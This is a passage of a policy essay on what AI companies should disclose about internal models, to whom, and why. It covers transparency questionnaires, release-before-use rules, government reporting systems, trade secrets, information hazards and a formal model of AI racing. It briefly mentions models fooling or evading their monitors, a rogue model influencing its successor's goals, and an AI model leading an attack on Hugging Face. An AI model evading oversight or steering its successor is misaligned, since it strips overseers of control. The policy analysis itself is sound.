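This is easier for a company to accept than Kokotajlo and Ball's programme, and it reveals less. The company publishes the system card when it deploys the model, so the public might never see one for a model kept inside the company, such as Model 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards closing this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes that companies should have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and should publicly disclose serious incidents.

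### What companies would disclose

Charnock and colleagues (April 2026) give the most detailed list of questions for companies. The questions concern models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as research, safety testing and generating training data. Their definition includes models that the public can also use, so a company could not avoid the questions by releasing the model. They admit that answering has drawbacks and suggest ways to reduce them.

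| Category | Sample questions | Costs of answering | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? How do they score on tests of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models goes to them? | Reveals strategy, may push rivals to hurry, and testing takes effort | Publish rounded or delayed figures; test after major updates or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
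| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Describe uses broadly in public and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Could help attackers or reveal weak safeguards | Publish a general account and send sensitive details through secure channels |
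| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What happens after worrying behaviour? | Could embarrass the company and discourage it from examining itself | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Some of these answers would be easy to understand. If a company said that human experts now review 20% of the changes to its training process, down from 80% the year before, readers could see that people were checking less of it without knowing how the training works. Other answers would need more context. A larger share of computing power for internal models might mean that AI is taking over more of the research, or that sales were slow that month.

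The questions about safeguards have become more pressing since the summer's incidents, in which the models ran without their usual protections. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually explain its alignment practices without helping an attacker, but a precise description of a monitor could show an attacker, or the model itself, how to get past it.

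If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. They prefer a report separate from system cards, published at least every 90 days and sooner after a significant change, because a new product's system card could leave out research unrelated to that product.

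Their remedies conflict somewhat with Cotra's aims. They repeatedly suggest giving the public a summary and a few trusted outsiders the details, whereas Cotra complains that published documents are already too general for other scientists to use. Their examples of outsiders improving safety show that outside scrutiny can work, but they come mostly from private access, so they don't show that everyone needs the details. Government testers in Britain and the United States, for instance, found ways around unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies then strengthened them.

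### Releasing models before using them

Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research, which would let people examine those models directly. He thinks the gap between internal and public models is bad for transparency and makes the AI race worse, though he doesn't expect the rule to slow AI development enough by itself.

Patel suggests a stricter version, in which a model would have to be public for 90 days before the company could use it to build its successor. He was amending Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which did not require the company to release the model during that time. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation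 of AI research by about two months.

Under either rule, outsiders could learn things that they could not learn from a written report. A bank could try the model on its own software, and academics could run tests that the company had not thought of. Brinton's rule would also remove the lead of about 5 points that he found for Anthropic's internal models, at least for those it used in research. Under Patel's rule, the public would have each model for 90 days before the company could build on it, which is around 7 points of progress at the recent rate.

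But people would still not know how much work the models did inside the company, what had gone wrong, or how fast the research was going. Patel would also allow the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that adversaries could not use it to improve their own models. Outsiders then could not test the ability that matters most for judging how quickly AI might improve itself.

The main danger is that a company might release a model just to be allowed to use it internally. When Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, Brinton's rule would have required it either to release a model with strong hacking abilities or to do its research without its best tool. Because the best internal models speed up a company's own work, the company could be strongly tempted to release one with poor safeguards.

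Patel answers that companies should still take the time to build safeguards, and that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in a data centre where it is building the next model. He compares keeping such a model for internal use to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

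This is a good answer to the worry that the model itself will misbehave, but a less convincing one to the worry that people will misuse it. A model might follow its developers' instructions and still be able to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A few thousand employees are much less likely to include that terrorist than hundreds of millions of users are. Patel says that monitors too weak to catch such a user can't be trusted to catch a rogue model either. That may be right, but the company can identify its staff, control their access and search their records in ways that it cannot with the public.

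*Beware delaying public deployment* weighs these risks in more detail and tentatively supports releasing models first, at least once they can do nearly all AI research. It mainly argues that an AI system that builds its successor can influence the successor's goals, so it may be too late to intervene by the time a dangerous successor is ready for release. The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It says the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that a public model helps other developers with their research.

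Brinton's rule would be safer if a government could also block the release of a model with inadequate safeguards. The company would then have to stop using the model for research until the safeguards were good enough, and could not avoid the delay by releasing it early. Amodei has proposed letting governments block both releases and internal use.

A milder proposal would give access only to experts, and the public would learn only what they chose to pass on. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests that a company using a model internally should have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to independent evaluators. Under such a rule, safety teams elsewhere might have noticed problems in the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators would have to stop companies from offering a weakened copy or charging absurd prices. The essay acknowledges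 that the policy would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping companies that are behind.

### Whether the public can use the information

The case for publishing technical details, such as the error rate of a monitoring system, requires only that some readers can use them and explain them to others, even if most people can't. Most patients never read the results of a drug trial, for example, but they still benefit when independent statisticians do.

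Cotra's experience at METR gives some support to this. For months, only a very small group there could see and discuss everything the companies had provided for its risk report. Once the companies had finished their redactions and METR could talk to more people, she writes, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. This is one participant's account, and she doesn't list the new ideas, but it suggests that even specialists miss things when they can't talk to their colleagues.

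The objection is much stronger for some other information. A resident can't repair a flaw in the software that runs water pumps, and publishing the details would mostly help attackers. Residents might still want to know that models could now find such flaws, since that could affect how they vote or how much their town spends on security.

### Reassuring reports

Companies that must publish reports may learn to make them reassuring. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who grades AI companies' documents, quotes this remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) to show that a long document can still be incomplete.

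A company can mislead the public without breaking a ban on false statements, such as the one in Anthropic's framework. It could truthfully report that its monitors caught 95% of staged sabotage attempts, but not mention that the attempts were crude. If it also published the attempts, other researchers could see how easy they were to catch and try harder ones. This is a practical advantage of Cotra's approach, which asks for the evidence as well as the company's conclusion.

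Requiring every company to answer the same questions would also help. A candid company may now get worse headlines than one that says nothing, but under a common rule silence would attract attention too. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use published statements against them. That seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can check those statements, and they accept that a company could understate its risks.

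They also warn that companies may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find. But one question on their list is whether the company has tested if its models can fool its monitors. A company that had skipped the test would have to lie, refuse to answer or publicly admit it.

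## The case for telling governments and vetted parties first

Suppose tests show that a company's unreleased model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Publishing the evidence could show terrorists what had become possible, but keeping quiet would leave vaccine makers and the firms that sell custom DNA no time to prepare. Some researchers and officials therefore want companies to tell people who can act on the finding and keep it confidential while they do. In tiered disclosure, a few vetted recipients get the full details and everyone else gets a summary.

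This position starts from the idea of an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. In the water-pump example, warning the software's maker privately worked much better than publishing the flaw. But a virus has no manufacturer to warn. A government can press DNA sellers to screen their orders and can use its intelligence services to find out whether foreign groups have the same ability, while a company can do little of this alone.

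*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) argues that defenders can get ahead of attackers only if the attackers either don't know that a dual-use capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Neither condition is likely to last long. Employees talk, thieves may copy a model, and other developers learn to train equally capable models for less money. A company that delays reporting therefore leaves defenders less time to prepare.

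### Three designs for reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that every developer of frontier models could join, either voluntarily or because a law required it. Only governments would receive the developer's training plans, data and methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society would all receive test results, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. An accident report would describe what went wrong without revealing how the company had built the model.

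A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it filed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. The recipients would decide how to respond. For example, a rival might tighten its safety policy after reading about a new danger, and national security officials might ask for more tests.

Deciding who should receive which information can be hard. As Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, a good method of aligning a model is both a safeguard and a technical advance that a company may want to keep from its rivals. Their examples of facts that other developers would receive also include evidence that a model can break cryptographic systems. A company might hesitate to share this with every competitor, even without explaining how the model does it.

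They leave open when a report would be due. It could be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses some threshold of ability or risk. A deadline tied to deployment is easier to check, but by then the model might have been in use inside the company for months.

Companies would also worry about their reputations, lawsuits and being the only one to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from the reports that rivals see, protecting companies from liability arising from reporting, and having each company pay a deposit that is refunded if it takes part in good faith. Removing names may not achieve much in an industry with so few leading developers, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers could sometimes guess the company from the tests it ran.

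*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes that anyone who discovers a dual-use capability should report it to a coordinator, ideally a US government office chosen by Congress. Dual-use capabilities can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, and the proposal mainly concerns those that could help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or let a model evade human control. The finder could be the developer, a government tester, an evaluator such as METR or an unaffiliated researcher. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", meaning agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the harm.

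In one of its imagined cases, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. After CISA checks the finding, the government and the company can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. Officials might also order tests of similarly sized models to learn whether the ability is widespread, and ask the company to protect its model better against theft.

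The difficulty with this design is deciding what counts as a reportable ability. Many of the experts complained unprompted that existing definitions were too vague. With a vague definition, cautious companies would report almost everything, much as Justice Clark expected therapists to do after *Tarasoff*, while others would report too little. The proposal's working definition came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

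A government could hear earlier still under the proposal by Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to give trusted parties such as their home governments the details that they could not publish. Belfield works out what they could share before a major training run begins:

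- the expected start and end dates
- the amount of computing power
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences
- the expected abilities of the model, and whether it may approach a risk threshold
- plans for monitoring the model during training
- the location, ownership, size and energy source of the data centre
- security measures
- who will test the model, and how much time and support they will have.

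Officials could check some of these answers against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company planned an enormous training run but predicted a modest model, an official could ask why. Evaluators could also book staff for the right month, and people could later check whether they got the time the company promised.

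Belfield would give the public less detail than governments on some items. For example, a company could tell the public that its security met its commitments and tell its government exactly which measures it used. He is less definite about dates and computing power. Schools and job centres could use the notice to prepare, but rivals could use it to change their own release plans, and he leaves companies and governments to weigh the benefit against the risk.

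A forecast made before training can also be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that developers can change what a model can do after the main training run, through methods such as reinforcement learning that may need little extra computing power. Belfield's notice would tell a government that a model was coming, but the government would still need something like the coordinated disclosure system to find out if the model had an ability nobody had predicted.

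### What companies already share

The nearest thing to Kolt and colleagues' exchange between developers is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, and they may use what they learn only for purposes related to safety and security.

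The first category is flaws in the AI models themselves. If a member's model found a flaw in hospital software, the agreement would not obviously cover that flaw, though it might cover the model's ability to find it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust, while incident reporting follows a particular event and usually requires the company to notify an authority. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. That seems plausible, though the distinction also suits the Forum's members, who decide for themselves what to share. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and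 security improvements" but gives no examples. It is still exploring how to share information with governments, so a company's rivals hear about a danger through this channel but officials do not.

Governments learn more when they test models themselves, because they don't have to rely entirely on a company's account. Anthropic and OpenAI have let a US government centre test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

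President Trump expanded the American arrangement in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, so that groups such as critical infrastructure operators could prepare. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover.

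The order also set up a clearing house for software flaws, led by the Treasury. It is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. It resembles the coordinator in the 2024 proposal, but it deals with software flaws rather than the abilities of models more generally.

The framework leaves out much of what companies privately know. Its tests cover cyber abilities, so they would not reveal that a model could help make a virus or that AI was speeding up a company's research. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development, but the 30 days end with a planned release, and Anthropic never planned to release Model 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement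 soon* (2026) reports that Meta had not signed up as of late June.

### The dispute over who tests first

In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

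On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that companies could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Security is a reasonable argument for going to one government first. If a model can break into American government networks, every extra tester is another person who might leak that fact or lose control of the model. But a second institute may notice something the first one missed, and Britain's has about eight times the budget of the American centre, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Waiting for the American review could therefore delay the better-funded British one and any warning that came out of it.

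### Whether a government told in secret is accountable

Under the argument from democratic control, companies must inform the people who can lawfully decide, and a government is an obvious candidate. But voters can't judge what a government does with the information if it receives it in secret and acts on it under secret rules.

The White House finished its AI framework in August 2026 but would not reveal its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that the companies that had read the rules were large, while open-source developers had mostly missed the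 preview.

The campaign group Protect Democracy sued, and the government then handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

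Executive Order 14409 says that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one anyway. Its main evidence is that export controls forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market ten days after the order, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners until the government approved a wider launch. The think tank warns that, with no public rules, an administration could secretly give a new model to the Republican Party before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. This is a hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that it has happened. The James Madison Institute, on the other side of American politics, similarly expects any such choke point to become "a tool of political power".

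Secret rules may also discourage companies from reporting problems. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the June decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. A company that sees a rival lose a product this way has a reason to say less about its own problems.

Officials can keep a dangerous fact secret and still publish the rules for handling it. The government could publish who receives reports, what recipients may do with them and how a company can appeal, without revealing anything about any model. The coalition's letter asked for the framework, not for test results. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure of such decisions, court review and perhaps a power for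 Congress to overrule them. However, developers could design models to fall just below a published threshold. Officials could keep the exact test questions classified and still publish the kinds of ability they test for.

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government body needs to receive this information: the ability to keep secrets, technical skill, the power and resources to act, and independence. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, looks weak on at least the last two. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry,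 while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Even a strong agency has trouble keeping secrets. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different kinds of information to different agencies, which would limit how much a single theft could reveal. The 2024 coordinated disclosure proposal also considers a coordinator outside government. Such a body could protect the work from political pressure but would have no power to make anyone act.

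### Whether the government may use the knowledge to attack

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A software flaw can help it spy on an adversary, but only until the software's maker repairs it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell the maker about such a flaw or keep it secret. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, representatives of several departments weigh its value for spying, policing or military operations against the danger of leaving it unrepaired. The charter favours telling the maker in most cases, but outsiders rarely learn about individual decisions.

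In a well-known failure, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could exploit it with a tool called EternalBlue. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, and patients with no connection to American intelligence suffered.

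An AI company that finds a flaw can reduce this danger by telling the software's maker and the government at the same time. Officials then can't keep the flaw open by staying silent. This works less well for weaknesses in encryption, such as those that companies reported to the US government in 2026, because replacing a widely used encryption method can take years.

A government with access to the model itself, rather than a report of one flaw, could use it to search for others that the company never hears about. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review period is meant to let agencies probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. In a memorandum signed three days after Executive Order 14409, the president also directed agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. This doesn't show that the government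 has used early access to prepare attacks, but the agencies that test the models have reasons to do so.

Companies can ask officials to accept limits on how they use a model in return for access. The order allows for such limits, and Forum members already accept similar ones when they share information with each other. A government could also publicly promise not to turn a new ability into a weapon. The coordinated disclosure proposal compares this with the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members must file annual reports on their peaceful research. Promises about software would be harder to check, since an agency can run a model in any data centre.

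If the company owed a warning to the people who depend on the faulty software, telling only the government does not warn them, and they are still in danger if the government keeps the flaw to itself. That is true even if, as some people will argue, elected governments are entitled to spy on their enemies and a company has no business deciding otherwise.

### What people in other countries are owed

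A hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in Chicago, but Kenya's government will probably not be among the first to hear about a flaw. American officials can argue that they answer to American voters, and that telling each additional government makes a leak more likely. In June 2026 the administration went further and temporarily barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, a decision the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic".

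The arguments for a duty to warn mostly don't depend on nationality. Under the Kew Gardens principle, the duty depends on who is in need and who can help, and a company that creates a risk creates it for foreigners too. The argument from consent is an even clearer reason to warn others besides the US government, because that government doesn't decide on behalf of people in Britain or Kenya.

How much foreign governments lose by hearing later depends on the danger. A software maker that fixes a flaw can send the fix to customers everywhere, so a short delay in telling those governments may do little harm. No such fix exists for a model that helps people make biological viruses. Each country has to prepare its own laboratories and hospitals, and a health ministry that hears six months late has six months less to prepare them.

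The coordinated disclosure proposal would have the US government pass information to other governments that might be affected. It could do so through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Most countries belong to neither. Companies could give other governments a summary instead, for example telling a health ministry that models can now help amateurs with a certain kind of virus without explaining how. A hostile government would also learn something from the summary, but much less than from the full test results.

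Early secrecy also depends on developers cooperating. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including the advanced Chinese model families Kimi K3 and Qwen. If a Chinese company released an open model with the same ability, attackers everywhere would have it immediately, and the countries nobody had warned would be the least prepared.

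## The case for keeping knowledge inside the company

A company can publish a secret later but can't make a published fact secret again, which is a reason to stay quiet when nobody is sure what others could do with the information. People who want AI companies to keep most of their knowledge inside give four other reasons: companies own what they discover; they have made promises to investors, staff and customers; thieves and attackers can read published reports; and news of fast progress may make rivals hurry.

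On this view, silence should be the normal choice, and anyone who wants disclosure has to justify it. Someone who holds this view can still oppose lying and make exceptions for emergencies.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Suppose an AI company spends $100 million on finding a training method that cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by a fifth. The company saves $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. If it had to publish the method instead of keeping it as a trade secret, each of its rivals could save $200 million without paying for the research. The company would then gain less than any of its rivals, and it might leave the research to others next time.

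Philosophers have disputed how much the argument from incentives proves. In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), Edwin Hettinger examined the usual defences of patents, copyrights and trade secrets. He rejected the claims that people naturally own the fruits of their mental labour and that they deserve ownership as a reward for it. He thought the argument from incentives was the best one, but inconclusive, because nobody had settled whether these rights are the best way to get new ideas produced and spread. AI companies may need less encouragement than most inventors, since even a few months' lead is worth a great deal to them.

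Another defence of trade secret law is that it protects confidences, whether or not it encourages innovation. The law also covers customer lists and cost figures, which businesses would compile anyway. It mainly forbids bad behaviour, such as theft, bribery and breaking a confidence, and it lets a rival take a product apart or make the same discovery independently. So a trade secret is more like something told in confidence than a piece of land. The legal scholar Michael Risch reaches a compatible conclusion in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, where none of the justifications he develops rests primarily on an incentive to innovate. An AI company with thousands of employees has a weaker claim to privacy than an individual does, but its researchers need to share half-finished ideas with each other without making them public.

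Neither defence gives a company a right to hide a danger, and the incentive argument is much stronger for some AI secrets than for others. Companies invest in research to get better training methods, and having to publish those methods would reduce the reward. A figure for how fast the research is going is only a by-product, so having to publish it would discourage research only if rivals could profit from it.

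### Promises to investors, staff and customers

Some of the information inside an AI company belongs to other people. A bank may have given a model its lending records, or a law firm its clients' documents, on the understanding that nobody else would see them. Publishing an accident report can also expose other people's information unintentionally. If Anthropic published the full records of how its models broke into three companies during testing, hackers might learn how those companies' networks are laid out. The companies could reasonably ask Anthropic to stay silent, at least until they had repaired the damage.

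Staff have an interest in secrecy too. Engineers are more likely to write down an embarrassing mistake if they expect only their colleagues to read it, so if a company published every internal report, the reports might soon become less honest. But a company can protect its staff without hiding what happened. NASA collects confidential reports of errors and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removes the details that would identify them, and then publishes the reports.

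Investors paid for the research and expect to profit from it. Directors who gave away a valuable method would be giving away the investors' money, which is what Friedman objected to. However, secrecy can also hurt investors, who lose money if a hidden danger leads to an accident. People deciding whether to buy shares want to know about such dangers, and Anthropic warned them in its S-1 that its progress might soon accelerate dramatically.

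A promise of secrecy also can't cancel a company's duty to people who never agreed to that promise. If a model has found a flaw that endangers hospital patients, the company can't excuse its silence by citing a promise to investors not to discuss its research. It should have included an exception for such cases in the promise. Promises of secrecy are therefore a good reason to remove names, customer data and valuable methods from a disclosure, but they rarely justify saying nothing.

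### Dangerous recipes and dangerous news

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Before 1945, for instance, a capable physicist could start work from the idea of a fission bomb, and proof that such a bomb was possible made others more likely to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. Attackers have many options, and a published list of a country's worst weaknesses helps them choose which to try first.

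An AI company has all these kinds of information. Working attack code is a data hazard, and so is the exact series of questions that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. The bare statement that a model can now do such things is an idea hazard. A report that ranks which industries are least prepared is an attention hazard, even if every fact in it is public.

The case for secrecy is very strong for detailed recipes, because criminals need them and voters don't. News of a result, without the recipe behind it, is more useful to the public and less useful to criminals, but it can still be worth a lot to a rival. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for improving its models, only one of which works, and each costs $50 million to test. If it tested them in random order, it would spend about $275 million on average before finding the right one. If it learned which one had worked elsewhere, it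 would spend $50 million. If it learned only that one of the ten had worked, it would save nothing on the search, but it would know the search was worth paying for.

Even safety research can help attackers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A thorough public report on the danger could then guide attackers. A company that writes everything down for outsiders also creates more copies to steal. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about an international race to build advanced AI. The theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events in all of them. This shows what the players expected, though not how often such thefts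 happen.

Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A rival might similarly learn where to look from a blacked-out paragraph in a risk report.

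In discussing military research, Bostrom suggests that a country may be able to keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemies. If so, inventing new generations faster won't increase its lead for long, and will only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. A country that is already far ahead might do better to slow down. If AI secrets leak in the same way, a company that is seriously worried about misuse has a reason to make dangerous discoveries more slowly as well as to guard them. This makes it hard to take the worry at face value when a company cites it only to explain why it keeps its knowledge secret.

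### How news of progress could make rivals hurry

The argument from racing applies even if a company reveals no methods and nobody who reads the news means harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the fear that when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond quickly with their own releases and often cut planned safety tests short. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment.

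*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

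Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The result depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1 in each case:

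- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses s = µ / (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses s = x / (e × n − e + 1).
- If every team knows every skill, the winner's safety is s = Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between the two most skilled teams.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 2, and nobody knows anything, the formula gives s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both teams take every precaution. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a one-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to reduce its safety.

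When each team knows its own skill, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / 2. A team with a skill of 1.5 has a 75% chance of being the stronger one, so it chooses a safety level of 0.75 to avoid ruining a likely victory. A team with a skill of 0.4 chooses only 0.2, since it is unlikely to win without taking more risk.

Now suppose the teams have skills of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know it. If the stronger team kept its safety at 0.75, its score would be 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The weaker team could beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. It would then have a 60% chance of causing a disaster, but it would take that risk because it gets nothing if its rival succeeds. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The weaker team can't beat that even with no precautions, so the stronger team wins, but with a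 70% chance of causing a disaster.

| Chance of disaster (two teams, e = 1, µ = 2) | Average over all races | Skills of 1.5 and 1.2 | Skills of 1.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own skill | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| Everyone knows every skill | 42% | 70% | 0% |

More knowledge raises the average risk because strong teams are careful only when they can't see how close their rivals are. If skills are private, the winner is reckless only when its skill is low, and a team with low skill wins only if the other team is weak too. If skills are public, two strong teams are both reckless whenever their skills are close. The difference in risk grows as skill becomes more important. With a maximum skill of 10 instead of 2, the average risk is 1.3% when skills are private and 9.7% when they are public.

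The last column of the table shows an exception. A team with a skill of 1.8 can take every precaution and still beat a team with a skill of 0.5, but it needs to know how far ahead it is. Public knowledge can also be safer on average when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 1.5, the risk is 33% when skills are private and 30% when they are public. The safest arrangement, in which teams don't know even their own skill, isn't available to companies that test their models every day. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to agree to stop racing.

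If companies could choose whether to reveal their skill, staying silent might not hide much either. A company that was far ahead would have a reason to say so, since this could persuade its rivals to give up. So rivals might take silence as a sign that the race was close.

### When openness lowers the risk

In this model research involves no luck. The team with the higher score always wins, so when two teams are close, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their competitors are two states that want a powerful and dangerous technology, and a state that is behind can still win by luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores (skill minus safety, as before), the first state's chance of winning is

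exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 5, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 62% of the time, and at m = 50 it wins more than 99% of the time, which is close to the original model.

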